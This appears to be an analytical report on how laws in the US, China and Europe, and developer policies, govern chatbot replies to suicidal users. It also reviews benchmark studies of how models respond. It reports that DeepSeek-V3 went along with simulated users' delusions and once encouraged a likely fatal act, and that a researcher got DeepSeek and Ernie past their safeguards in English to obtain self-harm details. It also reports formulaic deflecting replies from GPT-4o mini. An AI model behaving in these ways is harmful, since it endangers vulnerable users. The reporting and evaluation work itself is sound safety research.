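Newsom signed Adam's Law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. SB 243's referral rule still applies to users of all ages, and companies that allow children on their companion chatbots take on many more obligations.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is more flexible. When a company determines that a threat is credible and imminent, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to connect directly with 988 or a similar line, or do both. It may notify the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child. Contacting a parent becomes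 mandatory, where practicable, only after the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

Other provisions bar a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless it is a regulated medical device. If the man who lost his job were 16, a reply that called his thoughts a symptom of depression might break that rule, while the reply about loneliness would be safer. The chatbot also may not encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discourage them from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern. The law still allows supportive conversation, but a cautious company may decide that a short reply and a phone number carry less risk.

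By default, a child's session must end after an hour, and only a parent can change that limit. The text has no explicit exception for a child in crisis when the hour runs out. Companies must turn off memory of past conversations by default, but may keep information needed for the child's safety, which should allow notes like OpenAI's safety summaries. A company that doesn't check ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, so adults could face the same time limits.

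The current version restores the independent audits that the legislature cut in 2025, with the first due by January 2029 for existing chatbots. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue. Earlier versions included a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk and allowed punitive damages, according to the bill history from CalMatters (2026).

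The law also seems to leave a six-month gap. When it takes effect on January 1, 2027, it deletes SB 243's special protections for known minors, including the three-hour reminders, but the replacements don't start until July. Until then, children in California may have fewer statutory protections than in 2026, although the referral rule continues.

OpenAI helped negotiate the law and supported the final version. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) says the law could set a national standard. OpenAI's support makes commercial sense, because it already had parental alerts and would rather follow one California rule than fifty different ones.

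### Therapy laws and the federal government

A few states instead regulate who or what may provide therapy. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar law in 2025 that focuses on products marketed as able to provide mental health care. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies do with users' data.

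These laws were not written as crisis rules, and the Illinois act sets no procedure for a chatbot whose user mentions suicide. A general chatbot that comforts someone is probably not offering therapy, but its developer has an incentive to keep the distinction obvious. The easiest way to do that is to have the chatbot repeat that it isn't a therapist and that the user should see one. This advice is often good, but American developers' legal incentive to have their models favor professional help has nothing to do with what a particular user needs or can afford.

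The federal government has set no comparable crisis duties. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, to provide information about the safety of their AI companions, Lima-Strong reports. Such an inquiry can lead to enforcement but doesn't set a standard. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers unlawful. The order's plan for federal legislation would not override state child-safety laws. If Congress followed that plan, Adam's Law would be less likely to be overridden than the parts of SB 243 that protect adults.

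### Europe

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, and since August 2025 companies that break the ban have risked fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. The ban's conditions limit how far it protects suicidal users. The vulnerability must come from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, and the system must exploit it in a way that materially distorts the person's behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

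A companion app that pressured a depressed teenager to stay online, and worsened the teenager's condition, could fall under the ban. The man who lost his job might qualify because of his economic situation, but only if the chatbot exploited it. The ban would not cover a chatbot that failed to detect his distress, or detected it and gave him no hotline, because neither failure exploits him. The Act also requires providers to make clear that users are dealing with an AI, but it does not require them to detect suicidal ideation, refer the user or alert anyone. European privacy law makes alerting someone harder, because mental health information is specially protected and companies generally cannot share it without explicit consent or a specific legal exception.

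Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 addresses suicide directly. Services within its scope must tackle illegal content, including content that encourages or assists suicide, and must keep children away from content that promotes suicide or gives instructions for it. But Parliament wrote the Act for social media and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in 2024 that the Act applies to chatbots that search the web and to sites where users share chatbots they have made. As passed, the Act did not cover a chatbot that talks privately with one user and draws only on its training. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties restrict what a service may show, so even the extension would not require a chatbot to respond kindly or offer help to someone who says they want to die.

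### What the developers chose

OpenAI's Model Spec gives more specific instructions than any of these laws on how to talk to a suicidal person, and no American statute requires most of them. The October 2025 version prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The model was to make the user feel heard, encourage them to seek support and supply crisis resources where relevant, without changing the subject, leaving the conversation or pretending to know what the user was going through. The model could also ask questions or look for ways to keep the user safe from immediate danger.

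Two of the five values in the October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec are relevant to a mental health crisis. According to Newsroom America's summary, harm minimization means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These values could conflict when a user refuses help. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the revision with the earlier version and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the approach to suicide has probably not changed much. But he criticized many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases.

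OpenAI has additional rules for teenagers. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* calls for extra care with suicide, self-harm, and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgment. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets users who are discussing personal struggles ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, as long as there are no signs of risk. A business that builds on Claude can restrict the subjects it discusses, but Claude should still direct a user to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. Anthropic set this minimum itself and applies it in every country, so it covers more places than either state's law.

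Both companies sought outside advice. Anthropic has worked with the International Association for Suicide Prevention and with ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines around the world. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes a 65% to 80% reduction in undesirable responses to work with its clinicians, measured against the company's own definition of a desirable response. Members of OpenAI's clinician network have practiced in 60 countries, but that figure does not show how many worked in each. A psychiatrist who trained in Boston and spent a year practicing in Nairobi would add Kenya to the total without necessarily contributing a Kenyan view of suicide.

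The aims OpenAI (2025) lists for its Model Spec also include protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm". OpenAI announced parental controls, including alerts when a teenager is in acute distress, a week after the Raines sued. The timing suggests that the lawsuit at least sped up the decision, though the company may already have been working on the feature.

| Practice | Where the law requires it | What developers do | Connection to lawsuits |
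|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to a crisis line | New York and California, for companion chatbots | OpenAI and Anthropic include it in their general chatbots | OpenAI cites its referrals in defense against the Raines |
| Alert to a child's parent | California from July 2027, as one of two options in an imminent crisis | OpenAI alerts parents with linked accounts | Announced a week after the Raine suit |
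| Alert to a contact chosen by an adult | None of the laws above | OpenAI offers it as an option | Introduced while suits over deaths were pending |
| Continuing the conversation | None of the laws above | OpenAI and Anthropic favor it; Google's stated approach was to stop at high risk | No clear connection |
| No open-ended companion chats for minors | None of the laws above; California will limit their length and content | Character.AI adopted it in November 2025 | Adopted while the Garcia suit was pending |

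A company can withdraw anything in the third column that no law requires. OpenAI could end Trusted Contact now without breaking the New York or California statutes. After July 2027, it could still stop sending most parental alerts if it gave children in imminent danger a direct connection to a crisis line.

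## Whether family or authorities should be told

When an adult tells a companion chatbot that he intends to die, New York and California let him decide whether to call a crisis line, while China's Measures require the company to contact someone even if he objects. This difference is about who should decide what happens next, whereas many others between the regimes are matters of timing or drafting.

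### Two ideas of the user

Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (roughly, "value embedding and procedural defense", 2026), and traces the disagreement to different assumptions about users. In Xin's account, American law treats AI as a neutral tool and users as rational individuals, who can decide how attached to become to a chatbot and must accept the consequences. It intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. Chinese law treats users as vulnerable and part of a network of relationships, so a company that detects a serious risk must involve the people around the user.

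Xin prefers the Chinese approach and argues that the American one ignores how weak a person's position is against an algorithm. But Xin concedes that neither approach has yet been proven effective.

The article analyzes the draft Measures, so it describes a step, human takeover, that the final version dropped. The final version kept the duty to contact someone, and most of Xin's argument depends on that duty. A bigger problem for the argument is that American law also intervenes in extreme cases, including suicide, so both regimes act when a user wants to die.

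The contrast mostly disappears with children. Meta announced in July 2026 that it would alert parents when a teenager's AI chats suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). The alerts go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools (Hill, *Meta AI Expands Safety Provisions To Alert Parents If Teens Discuss Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI already sends such alerts, and Adam's Law provides for them in California. OpenAI may also notify law enforcement in rare cases of acute distress (Just Security, *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools*).

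American law lets therapists break confidentiality for adults too when a patient is in imminent danger, and federal health privacy rules let clinicians warn someone who could prevent the harm. These rules mostly permit disclosure, whereas China's Measures require it.

Singer and Sheehan offer a less philosophical explanation. American states rely on the threat of lawsuits and let companies choose their safeguards, while Chinese regulators prescribe the safeguards and supervise them centrally. A legislature that relies on lawsuits could leave alerts about adults to companies without believing that suicidal people are rational. But California specified an alert for children, which suggests that its legislators see adults differently. Xin's thesis is therefore strongest when limited to adults.

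### The family in Chinese mental health law

Older Chinese law gives relatives a large role in a crisis. The National People's Congress' *Mental Health Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) took effect in May 2013, and China Justice Observer's *Mental Health Law of China (2018)* lists it as still valid after a 2018 amendment. The law requires relatives who notice a possible mental disorder to help the person see a doctor and to watch over them. Schools must discuss students' mental health with their parents or other close relatives. That clause has no age limit and covers schools at every level, so it appears to include university students.

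If someone with a suspected disorder is in danger of self-harm, Article 28 requires close relatives, the person's employer and the local police to act immediately and take the person to a hospital for diagnosis. The hospital must keep the person there and assign a psychiatrist at once.

The family has the most power after the diagnosis, when a relative acting as guardian can overrule a psychiatrist if the patient is a danger only to himself. A hospital may admit such a patient, if his disorder is severe, only with his guardian's agreement. A guardian who refuses must look after him at home, and one who agrees can still take him out of the hospital at any time. When the patient is a danger to other people, the guardian can ask for a second diagnosis and an expert assessment but cannot veto the admission, and the police may help enforce it.

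*Notes on psychiatrist liability around the world regarding suicide* points out that guardians who refuse admission also assume responsibility for the patient, which seems to limit the psychiatrist's liability. A company that alerts a relative may hope to limit its own liability in the same way, by passing responsibility to the family.

The patient's wishes count for less. According to *From definition to protection*, an article on the right to refuse treatment in mainland China, the hospital or the guardian decides on compulsory admission. China Law & Policy's *China Passes Mental Health Law, Creating More Problems Than Solving Them* objects that no court oversees this decision, including when a relative has brought the person in.

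All this supports Xin, but Article 23 of the same law requires psychological counselors to respect their clients' privacy and keep what they say confidential. A counselor who thinks a client may have a mental disorder must advise the client to go to a hospital. The article contains no exception to confidentiality for suicide, though professional ethics codes generally include one. If the man who lost his job told a counselor that he meant to die, Article 23 would not require the counselor to call his parents, whereas a companion app that had their number would have to contact them.

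In China, an alert may also lead to the man being held in a hospital. If his parents believed that he had a mental disorder and was in danger, Article 28 would require them to take him to a hospital, and the hospital would have to keep him for diagnosis even if the alert had been triggered by a joke.

### The case for an alert

Someone can support alerts without sharing a Chinese view of the family. The argument has four premises:

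1. A company can tell which users are in danger.
2. The person it contacts will help.
3. Reaching that person quickly saves lives.
4. Saving a life matters more than keeping a secret.

If all four premises hold, it is hard to defend a company that knows someone intends to die and tells nobody. Each premise is true some of the time, so the case for an alert depends on how often they hold and what happens to users when one fails.

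### How many alerts would be right

Suppose a company has a million users, and 0.15% of them are at risk, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate for ChatGPT. Its detector flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Both accuracy figures are assumptions for illustration.

Of the 1,500 people at risk, the detector flags 1,350. Of the 998,500 who are not, it flags 1%, or 9,985. Only about 12% of the 11,335 alerts are correct, so roughly seven of every eight messages would go to the family of someone who was not at risk. The error rate is this high, even with a detector that sounds excellent, because so few people are at risk.

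China's Measures require an alert only when the user clearly expresses intent. Suppose a third of the people at risk, or 500, do so, and the detector still catches 90% of them. If it also still flagged 1% of the people who are not at risk, the narrower rule would make the results worse, with only 450 correct alerts and as many false ones as before. The rule helps only if explicit statements are easier to distinguish from ordinary conversation, so that the detector flags a smaller share of the people who are not at risk.

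| What triggers an alert | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct | People at risk missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sign of risk | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| Explicit intent | 99% | 450 | 9,985 | 4% | 1,050 |
| Explicit intent | 99.9% | 450 | about 1,000 | 31% | 1,050 |
| Explicit intent | 99.99% | 450 | about 100 | 82% | 1,050 |

*Illustrative figures per million users, 1,500 of whom are at risk.*

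The narrower rule could make most alerts correct, but it would miss 70% of the people at risk, including anyone who only hints. It also might not reach 99.99% specificity. Zhao Wenya, a Beijing lawyer quoted in Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’*, said that identifying suicidal intent is one of the challenges in carrying out the draft. Companion apps make this harder because a user may be playing a character who threatens suicide.

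But companion apps may attract more people in distress than ChatGPT does. If 1% of users were at risk, about 48% of the first detector's alerts would be correct. ByteDance's Maoxiang had 4.7 million monthly users in December 2025, according to Sixth Tone. If 0.15% of them were at risk, screening every user once with the first detector would produce about 47,000 false alerts.

Human review can reduce the errors. If reviewers dismissed nine of every ten false alarms and no true ones, 57% of the alerts in the first example would be correct. But strangers would have read something private from all 11,335 people, most of whom were never in danger.

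Even psychiatrists who can examine a patient disagree about what counts as danger. *The Implementation of China's Mental Health Law-Defined Risk Criteria for Involuntary Admission* (2018) found that only 45.3% of involuntary admissions in China met the legal criteria. Ma and Shao (2019), two psychiatrists in Shanghai, replied in a commentary that the study counted violent or impulsive acts, while the law also covers possible harm. A company must also decide whether to count possible harm when it sets its threshold for telling family or authorities, usually with much less information.

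A correct alert also doesn't mean the user would otherwise have died. If Litman's estimate of three or four deaths per hundred people at high risk applied here, 40 to 54 of the 1,350 people correctly flagged would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Preventing even some of those deaths could justify many awkward phone calls, but it is less clear that it could justify thousands of unnecessary trips to a psychiatric hospital.

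### When the contact makes things worse

Family and friends may usually be the best support, as WHO holds, but some people want to die partly because of how their families treat them. A violent husband could learn from an alert that his wife has been confiding in someone, and parents who would throw out a gay son could learn why he is unhappy. The parents of the man who lost his job may be kind, but if he thinks he is a burden, a panicked call from them could seem to confirm it.

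California makes an exception for alerts that would put a child at risk of serious harm. This protects a child who has mentioned abuse to the chatbot, but not one who has kept it secret. China's Measures have no such exception. The National People's Congress has prohibited domestic violence against people with mental disorders and made guardians who abandon them liable for the damage, but those remedies apply only after the harm has occurred.

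Letting the user choose the contact avoids many of these cases. OpenAI also sends the chosen person an explanation of the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week. Someone who feels unable to take on the responsibility can decline, and the user can ask another adult. The Measures do not require an emergency contact to agree, so a friend could first learn of the role when an alert arrives.

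The weakness of OpenAI's approach is that users have to arrange it in advance. Chatterjee (2026) warns in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* that the setup may be challenging for someone already in crisis. A lonely person may find naming someone the hardest part. Those who use the feature are likely to already have a friend they can trust with this, and they may need it least.

### Speed and surprise

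A suicidal crisis often passes, so someone who stays with the person for a few hours may save their life. An emergency contact can do that only if they see the message in time, live near enough and know what to do.

Checking for false alarms takes some of that time. OpenAI aims to review each case in under an hour, according to IT Brief New Zealand. That is quick for a person reading a sensitive conversation, but too slow if the user is already in immediate danger. Emergency services could do more then than a brother who gets a text message, but the Measures do not explicitly require a company to call them.

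Involving the police also has risks. In the United States, officers have killed some of the people in crisis they were sent to help. A false alarm is therefore more dangerous when it brings the police than when it sends a message to a friend.

Jeremy Daum objects to human takeover because a stranger's sudden arrival could make a crisis worse. The same concern applies to alerts, since an unexpected call from a parent may be just as much of a shock. The call is worse in one respect, because the user will have to see the parent again and can't just close the app, as they could with a stranger.

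OpenAI reduces the surprise by having ChatGPT first tell the user that it may notify the trusted contact, encourage the user to reach out to that person directly, and suggest ways to begin. Some users will then tell the contact themselves. But the warning may lead others to retract what they said or leave. Article 13 of the Measures does not require a warning, so a company could comply without giving one.

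Both schemes began in 2026, so it is too early to know whether either reduces deaths. The case for speed therefore relies on what is known about suicidal crises in general.

### Secrets and silence

Alerts could cause deaths as well as prevent them, if people stop telling chatbots that they are suicidal. This is a more serious objection to the fourth premise than confidentiality, because few people would let someone die to keep a secret.

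Therapy patients who conceal suicidal thoughts often say they were afraid of being hospitalized against their will. In experiments, teenagers have been more willing to confide in a doctor who promised confidentiality. Both findings suggest that some users would tell a chatbot less if it could alert their family or the authorities, though neither shows how users respond to such alerts.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died by suicide. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and her mother first heard her use the word "depression" around Thanksgiving 2024. An alert from ChatGPT might have told them how serious her condition was. But if Rottenberg had expected an alert, she might have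 hidden her suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT too.

A little algebra shows how much depends on the answer. Let *b* be the average benefit that a person at risk gets from a supportive conversation and a hotline number, and *a* the extra benefit of an alert. Let *d* be the share of people at risk who stop confiding because alerts exist. Without alerts, everyone at risk gets *b*. With alerts, only the remaining share, 1 − *d*, gets anything, and they get *a* + *b*. Alerts do more good than harm when

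(1 − *d*)(*a* + *b*) > *b*, or equivalently *a* > *b* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

If 20% of people went silent, an alert would need to add at least a quarter as much benefit as the conversation already provided. If half went silent, it would need to add at least as much benefit as the conversation did. The formula leaves out false alarms, which would raise the required benefit, and assumes that people who go silent get no help elsewhere.

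A company can influence *d*. If users know that only a clear statement of intent triggers an alert, they may feel free to discuss everything short of that, but those who don't want help will also know what not to say. Letting users choose the contact probably matters more, because someone who chose the contact has already accepted that this person may find out.

A company has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few that warrant an alert, so users lose some privacy even when no alert goes out. OpenAI does this too, but a Chinese provider must also collect emergency contacts and keep network logs, and regulators can inspect it. Under the Measures, alerts go to private contacts, and companies are not required to tell the police. Some users may still worry about who will see a record of their distress, especially if they blame officials for it. Chinese authorities have sometimes committed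 people with grievances against officials to psychiatric hospitals, and concern about such abuses helped lead to the Mental Health Law.

Most of these objections are much weaker against an alert that follows an explicit statement of intent, passes a human check, goes to someone the user chose and comes with a warning. OpenAI's version comes close to that but reaches only the people who set it up. The Chinese rule has an advantage here because providers ask for a contact at registration, when the user is probably calmer. A company could combine the two by asking every new user to name someone and letting them refuse or change their mind. Some who refused would have good reason to fear their families, and the chatbot would still need to offer them another way to reach a person.

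## How models from different countries behave in tests

Researchers test how models respond to suicidal users by sending the models messages about suicide or self-harm and grading the replies, often with another model as the judge. The tests measure how often models refer users to help, refuse to engage or say something harmful. They don't cover third-party notification, because the simulated users have no family to alert. DeepSeek's models appear in more of these tests than any other Chinese developer's, and they have ranked first in at least one and last in another.

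### DeepSeek beside American models

In *Between Help and Harm* (2026), Arnaiz-Rodriguez and co-authors from Spain, Britain and the Czech Republic sent 2,046 messages to five models from 2024 and 2025. They took the messages from public collections of counseling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. Each model received each message on its own, without a system prompt, and answered it three times. GPT-4o mini, one of the five, then graded every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

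| Model | Average grade | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | 4.94 | 0.26% | 1.2% at most |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 4.75 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 4.55 | 0.47% | 2.88% |

The averages overstate how well all five models handled crises, because about 60% of the messages didn't involve one. On messages about suicidal thoughts, GPT-4o mini averaged only 3.67. It often apologized, said it couldn't provide the help the user needed and suggested seeing a professional. DeepSeek's replies to those messages were harmful 0.96% of the time, compared with 0.35% for GPT-5 nano and 6.40% for Grok.

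GPT-4o mini graded its own replies along with the other models', but it did not appear to favor itself, since it gave its own replies the lowest average. Its grades were within one point of the human raters' 84% of the time, while the two humans were within one point of each other 95% of the time. A bigger problem is that the models were not comparable in size. DeepSeek-V3.2 was its developer's main model, while GPT-5 nano was the smallest in OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

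DeepSeek did this well even though Saltz and Leibowicz found no public policy on suicide from the company. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and co-authors found its replies formal and emotionally muted, with long factual explanations, so warmth doesn't explain its grade either.

Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, tested six models with the five-behavior checklist described earlier. The models were Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4.1, a small Llama 3.3 and a version of Grok that the paper calls Grok 4 in one place and Grok 3 elsewhere. Four psychologists wrote the prompts, all in English. They chose statements serious enough that an American therapist would have to consider whether the law required them to report or intervene. The statements concerned suicide, psychosis, domestic violence or child abuse.

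DeepSeek scored 0.83 out of 1 for giving a specific resource such as a hotline number, the highest of the six models, while Grok scored zero. But DeepSeek never invited the user to keep talking, and its overall score was 0.60, behind Claude at 0.88 and Gemini at 0.67. The other three models, including Grok, scored below 0.5 overall.

The researchers graded only 30 replies per model, and each score for a single behavior may depend on just six, since those scores are all multiples of one-sixth. Claude and Gemini were close behind DeepSeek on resources, so one more hotline number from either might have produced a tie.

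China Media Project tested Chinese apps rather than the underlying models. In September 2025, its researcher Alex Colville put eleven questions to DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, in both Chinese and English. The questions began innocently, and as soon as they became more worrying, all three chatbots told the user to seek professional help or talk to someone trusted, and listed hotlines in China or the United States.

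Colville also tried to get around the safeguards. The tactic had failed in Chinese, but in English DeepSeek and Ernie gave detailed information that could have helped someone hurt themselves, followed by a warning. Colville suggested that regulators may supervise the English versions less closely, but showing whether the language mattered would require experiments that vary only the language.

The evidence doesn't fully support Colville's claim that the results are damning for OpenAI. No American chatbot was asked the same eleven questions. Colville instead compared the Chinese replies with the Raine family's allegations about ChatGPT, which concern a far longer series of conversations. Eleven questions may also be too few to show whether a Chinese model's safeguards weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI's did.

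### Hotlines for the wrong country

Researchers at Wrocław Medical University sent increasingly severe messages to 29 apps promoted for mental health support, according to Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk*. No app met their criteria for an adequate response, and nearly half gave completely inadequate responses. The most common error was giving a wrong emergency number. Many apps gave American numbers when the user hadn't named a country. Even after the user named one, only slightly more than half gave the right local number.

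The app probably suggested an American hotline for someone in Warsaw because it didn't know where the user was, or because the model behind it had seen American numbers far more often than Polish ones. The error doesn't reflect an American view of suicide. A Chinese model can also default to American numbers. In an example from Santos and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 answered an English message about suicide by recommending emergency services and gave 911 as its example. It labeled the number as American, so a user in Manila could at least tell that they needed a different one.

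### Why one developer can come first and last

DeepSeek's worst result came from longer conversations with simulated users who were becoming psychotic. In August 2025 a researcher had Grok 4 play nine such users, each of whom sent twelve messages to each of eleven models, and then grade the replies. DeepSeek-V3 did by far the worst of the eleven. It often joined in the user's delusions, and in one conversation it encouraged an act that would probably have killed him. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rejected the delusions so bluntly that a therapist might have objected to its manner.

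This test used a different model, task and measure from the test in which DeepSeek nearly tied for first. DeepSeek-V3 is an earlier model than V3.2, and DeepSeek R1 was somewhat more skeptical than V3 with the same deluded users. The task probably mattered more than the model version. When a user's only message says that he wants to die, even a model that tends to agree with people can give the familiar reply of expressing concern and suggesting help. A user who spends twelve messages explaining a secret pattern in the prime numbers gives the same model many chances to agree before any danger is obvious. The scoring differed too, with graders giving credit for a hotline number in one test and for pushing back against a false belief in the other.

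American models' results also vary from test to test. Claude 4 Sonnet did well with these nine users but poorly on Spiral-Bench, a similar test whose simulated users seem to be under less stress. In another test of delusional conversations, reported by 404 Media, Grok and Gemini did worst, while Claude and the newest GPT model did best.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) graded 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm, each with its own criteria from a clinician. Meta had both the highest-scoring model, Muse Spark 1.2, which met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the lowest, the older Llama 4 Maverick, which met 41.2%. Llama 4 Maverick scored so low mainly because it often failed to notice that the user was in crisis.

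There are two reasons to discount Muse Spark's lead somewhat. Its replies had a median length of 747 words, against 320 for the models overall, and longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. Adjusting for length drops it from first to seventh. The researchers also work at Scale AI, which is partly owned by Meta, Muse Spark's developer, though a different panel of judges produced almost the same ranking. Neither reason accounts for a gap of 47 percentage points between two models from the same company.

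### A test in Chinese

Most Chinese-language research on AI and suicide is about detecting suicide risk. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), for example, tests whether a model can assess risk in group chats, and the earlier Chinese datasets it lists use posts from sites such as Weibo and Zhihu. Because these datasets don't test replies, a model could do well on all of them and still respond terribly to a suicidal user.

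*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents PsyCrisis, which tests how models reply to 608 messages that real people posted on Chinese counseling platforms and social media. Of these messages, 289 concern suicide, and the rest concern either deep hopelessness or self-injury without suicidal intent. GPT-4o judged each reply on five yes-or-no criteria, for a maximum of five points.

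DeepSeek averaged 3.86 and GPT-4o 3.25. Two Chinese models trained specifically for counseling did far worse, with EmoLLM averaging 1.26 and SoulChat 1.25, so building a model in China for Chinese users in distress evidently did not guarantee a good crisis reply. EmoLLM's replies averaged 44 Chinese characters and never suggested that the user seek help from anyone else.

DeepSeek outscored GPT-4o mostly because it more often asked open questions about what was troubling the user. It did so in 54% of its replies, compared with 19% for GPT-4o, and this difference accounts for 0.35 of the 0.61-point gap. GPT-4o suggested outside help slightly more often, in 93% of its replies compared with 88% for DeepSeek.

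Part of the remaining gap may be due to a scoring error. Cai and colleagues found that the judge sometimes gave a model credit for checking the user's safety when it had done so only in its reasoning, the working-out that some models write before they answer. They used DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning, to check the judge against human experts. GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning, so if the DeepSeek scores above also came from R1, the error could have raised DeepSeek's scores but not GPT-4o's. The judge's scores correlated moderately with the experts' (0.48).

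All four models did worse when the crisis involved the user's family. If Chinese models had learned a distinctive skill at handling family trouble, it should have appeared in these messages.

### What the scoring rewards

A grade depends on what the graders consider good care. PsyCrisis can be compared with the American checklist from Santos and colleagues and with the European scale for replies to suicidal thoughts. The preprint of *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) includes the European scale in full.

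| What the reply does | PsyCrisis | *Between Help and Harm* | Santos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows empathy | One point | Expected | One point |
| Addresses the danger | One point for asking about it | Top grade requires checking for immediate risk | One point for naming it explicitly |
| Asks about the person's distress | One point for open questions | Top grade asks how the user feels now | One point for inviting more conversation |
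| Teaches a way to calm down | One point | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Suggests a person who can help | One point for family, friends or a professional | Expected | One point |
| Gives a crisis line or other specific service | Not needed for a point | Top grade requires one suited to age and location | One point |
| Asks about a crisis plan | Not mentioned | Top grade | Not mentioned |
| Considers the user's culture | Not mentioned | Expected | Not mentioned |

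The most important difference between the two scales is how they score the inclusion of a crisis line. On a plain reading of PsyCrisis, each of the two replies to the man who lost his job would get about two points, one for empathy and one for suggesting someone who could help. On the European scale, the first reply would probably get a 4 because it includes a hotline and urges him to see a doctor. The second, which sends him to his mother or brother, could get a 3 because it leaves out the hotline.

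PsyCrisis measures how well a model follows international professional practice in Chinese, so comparing it with the other two does not amount to comparing a Chinese norm with a Western one. Cai and colleagues derived its criteria from WHO guidance and two papers in American psychology journals, and 20 licensed counselors then approved them. No criterion covers protecting the family's reputation, respecting parents or any other value that might set Chinese users apart.

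Only the European scale mentions culture. A reply that ignores "cultural concerns" can fall into its lowest category, alongside one that encourages suicide. But the researchers sent each message without giving the user's location or age. Unless a message contained a clue, the model had no information about the user's culture, and the judge could not check whether the reply suited it.

The sharpest disagreement is between European researchers. Wojciech Pichowicz, one of the Polish researchers, thinks a chatbot should tell a user in crisis "I cannot help you" and send them to a professional at once. Many of GPT-4o mini's replies came close to this, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and co-authors criticized them as formulaic and likely to discourage people from seeking help.

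Clinicians also disagree about whether the chatbot should keep the person talking. Santos and colleagues list this among the minimum standards. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) also treat it as best practice in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, and found that OLMo 2, an American open-source model, became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of risk accumulated. But *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, Sentio University's summary of the study by Santos and colleagues, says that what an AI system should do is an open question, and suggests that it might be more responsible to stop and firmly direct the user to a human.

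That uncertainty affects the ranking. Without the invitation, the other four behaviors average about 0.89 for Claude, 0.84 for Gemini and 0.75 for DeepSeek. Claude's lead over Gemini shrinks from 0.21 to about 0.05, so most of that lead came from a behavior whose value is disputed.

The clinicians who helped validate DistressBench agreed least on whether a model had recognized the crisis, because some wanted it to name the distress and others accepted a reply that showed understanding without naming it. Someone who grew up where people rarely mention suicide aloud might prefer the second kind of reply, which would earn no point on Santos and colleagues' checklist.

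Agreement among these tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tests aren't fully independent. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) contains some of the same scoring language as *Between Help and Harm*, nearly word for word. American models also do much of the judging. GPT-4o mini judged the European test, GPT-4o judged PsyCrisis, and a panel of Claude, Llama and Gemini judged DistressBench. Cai and colleagues tried Alibaba's Qwen3 as a judge, but GPT-4o agreed more closely with their human experts.

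### Newer models

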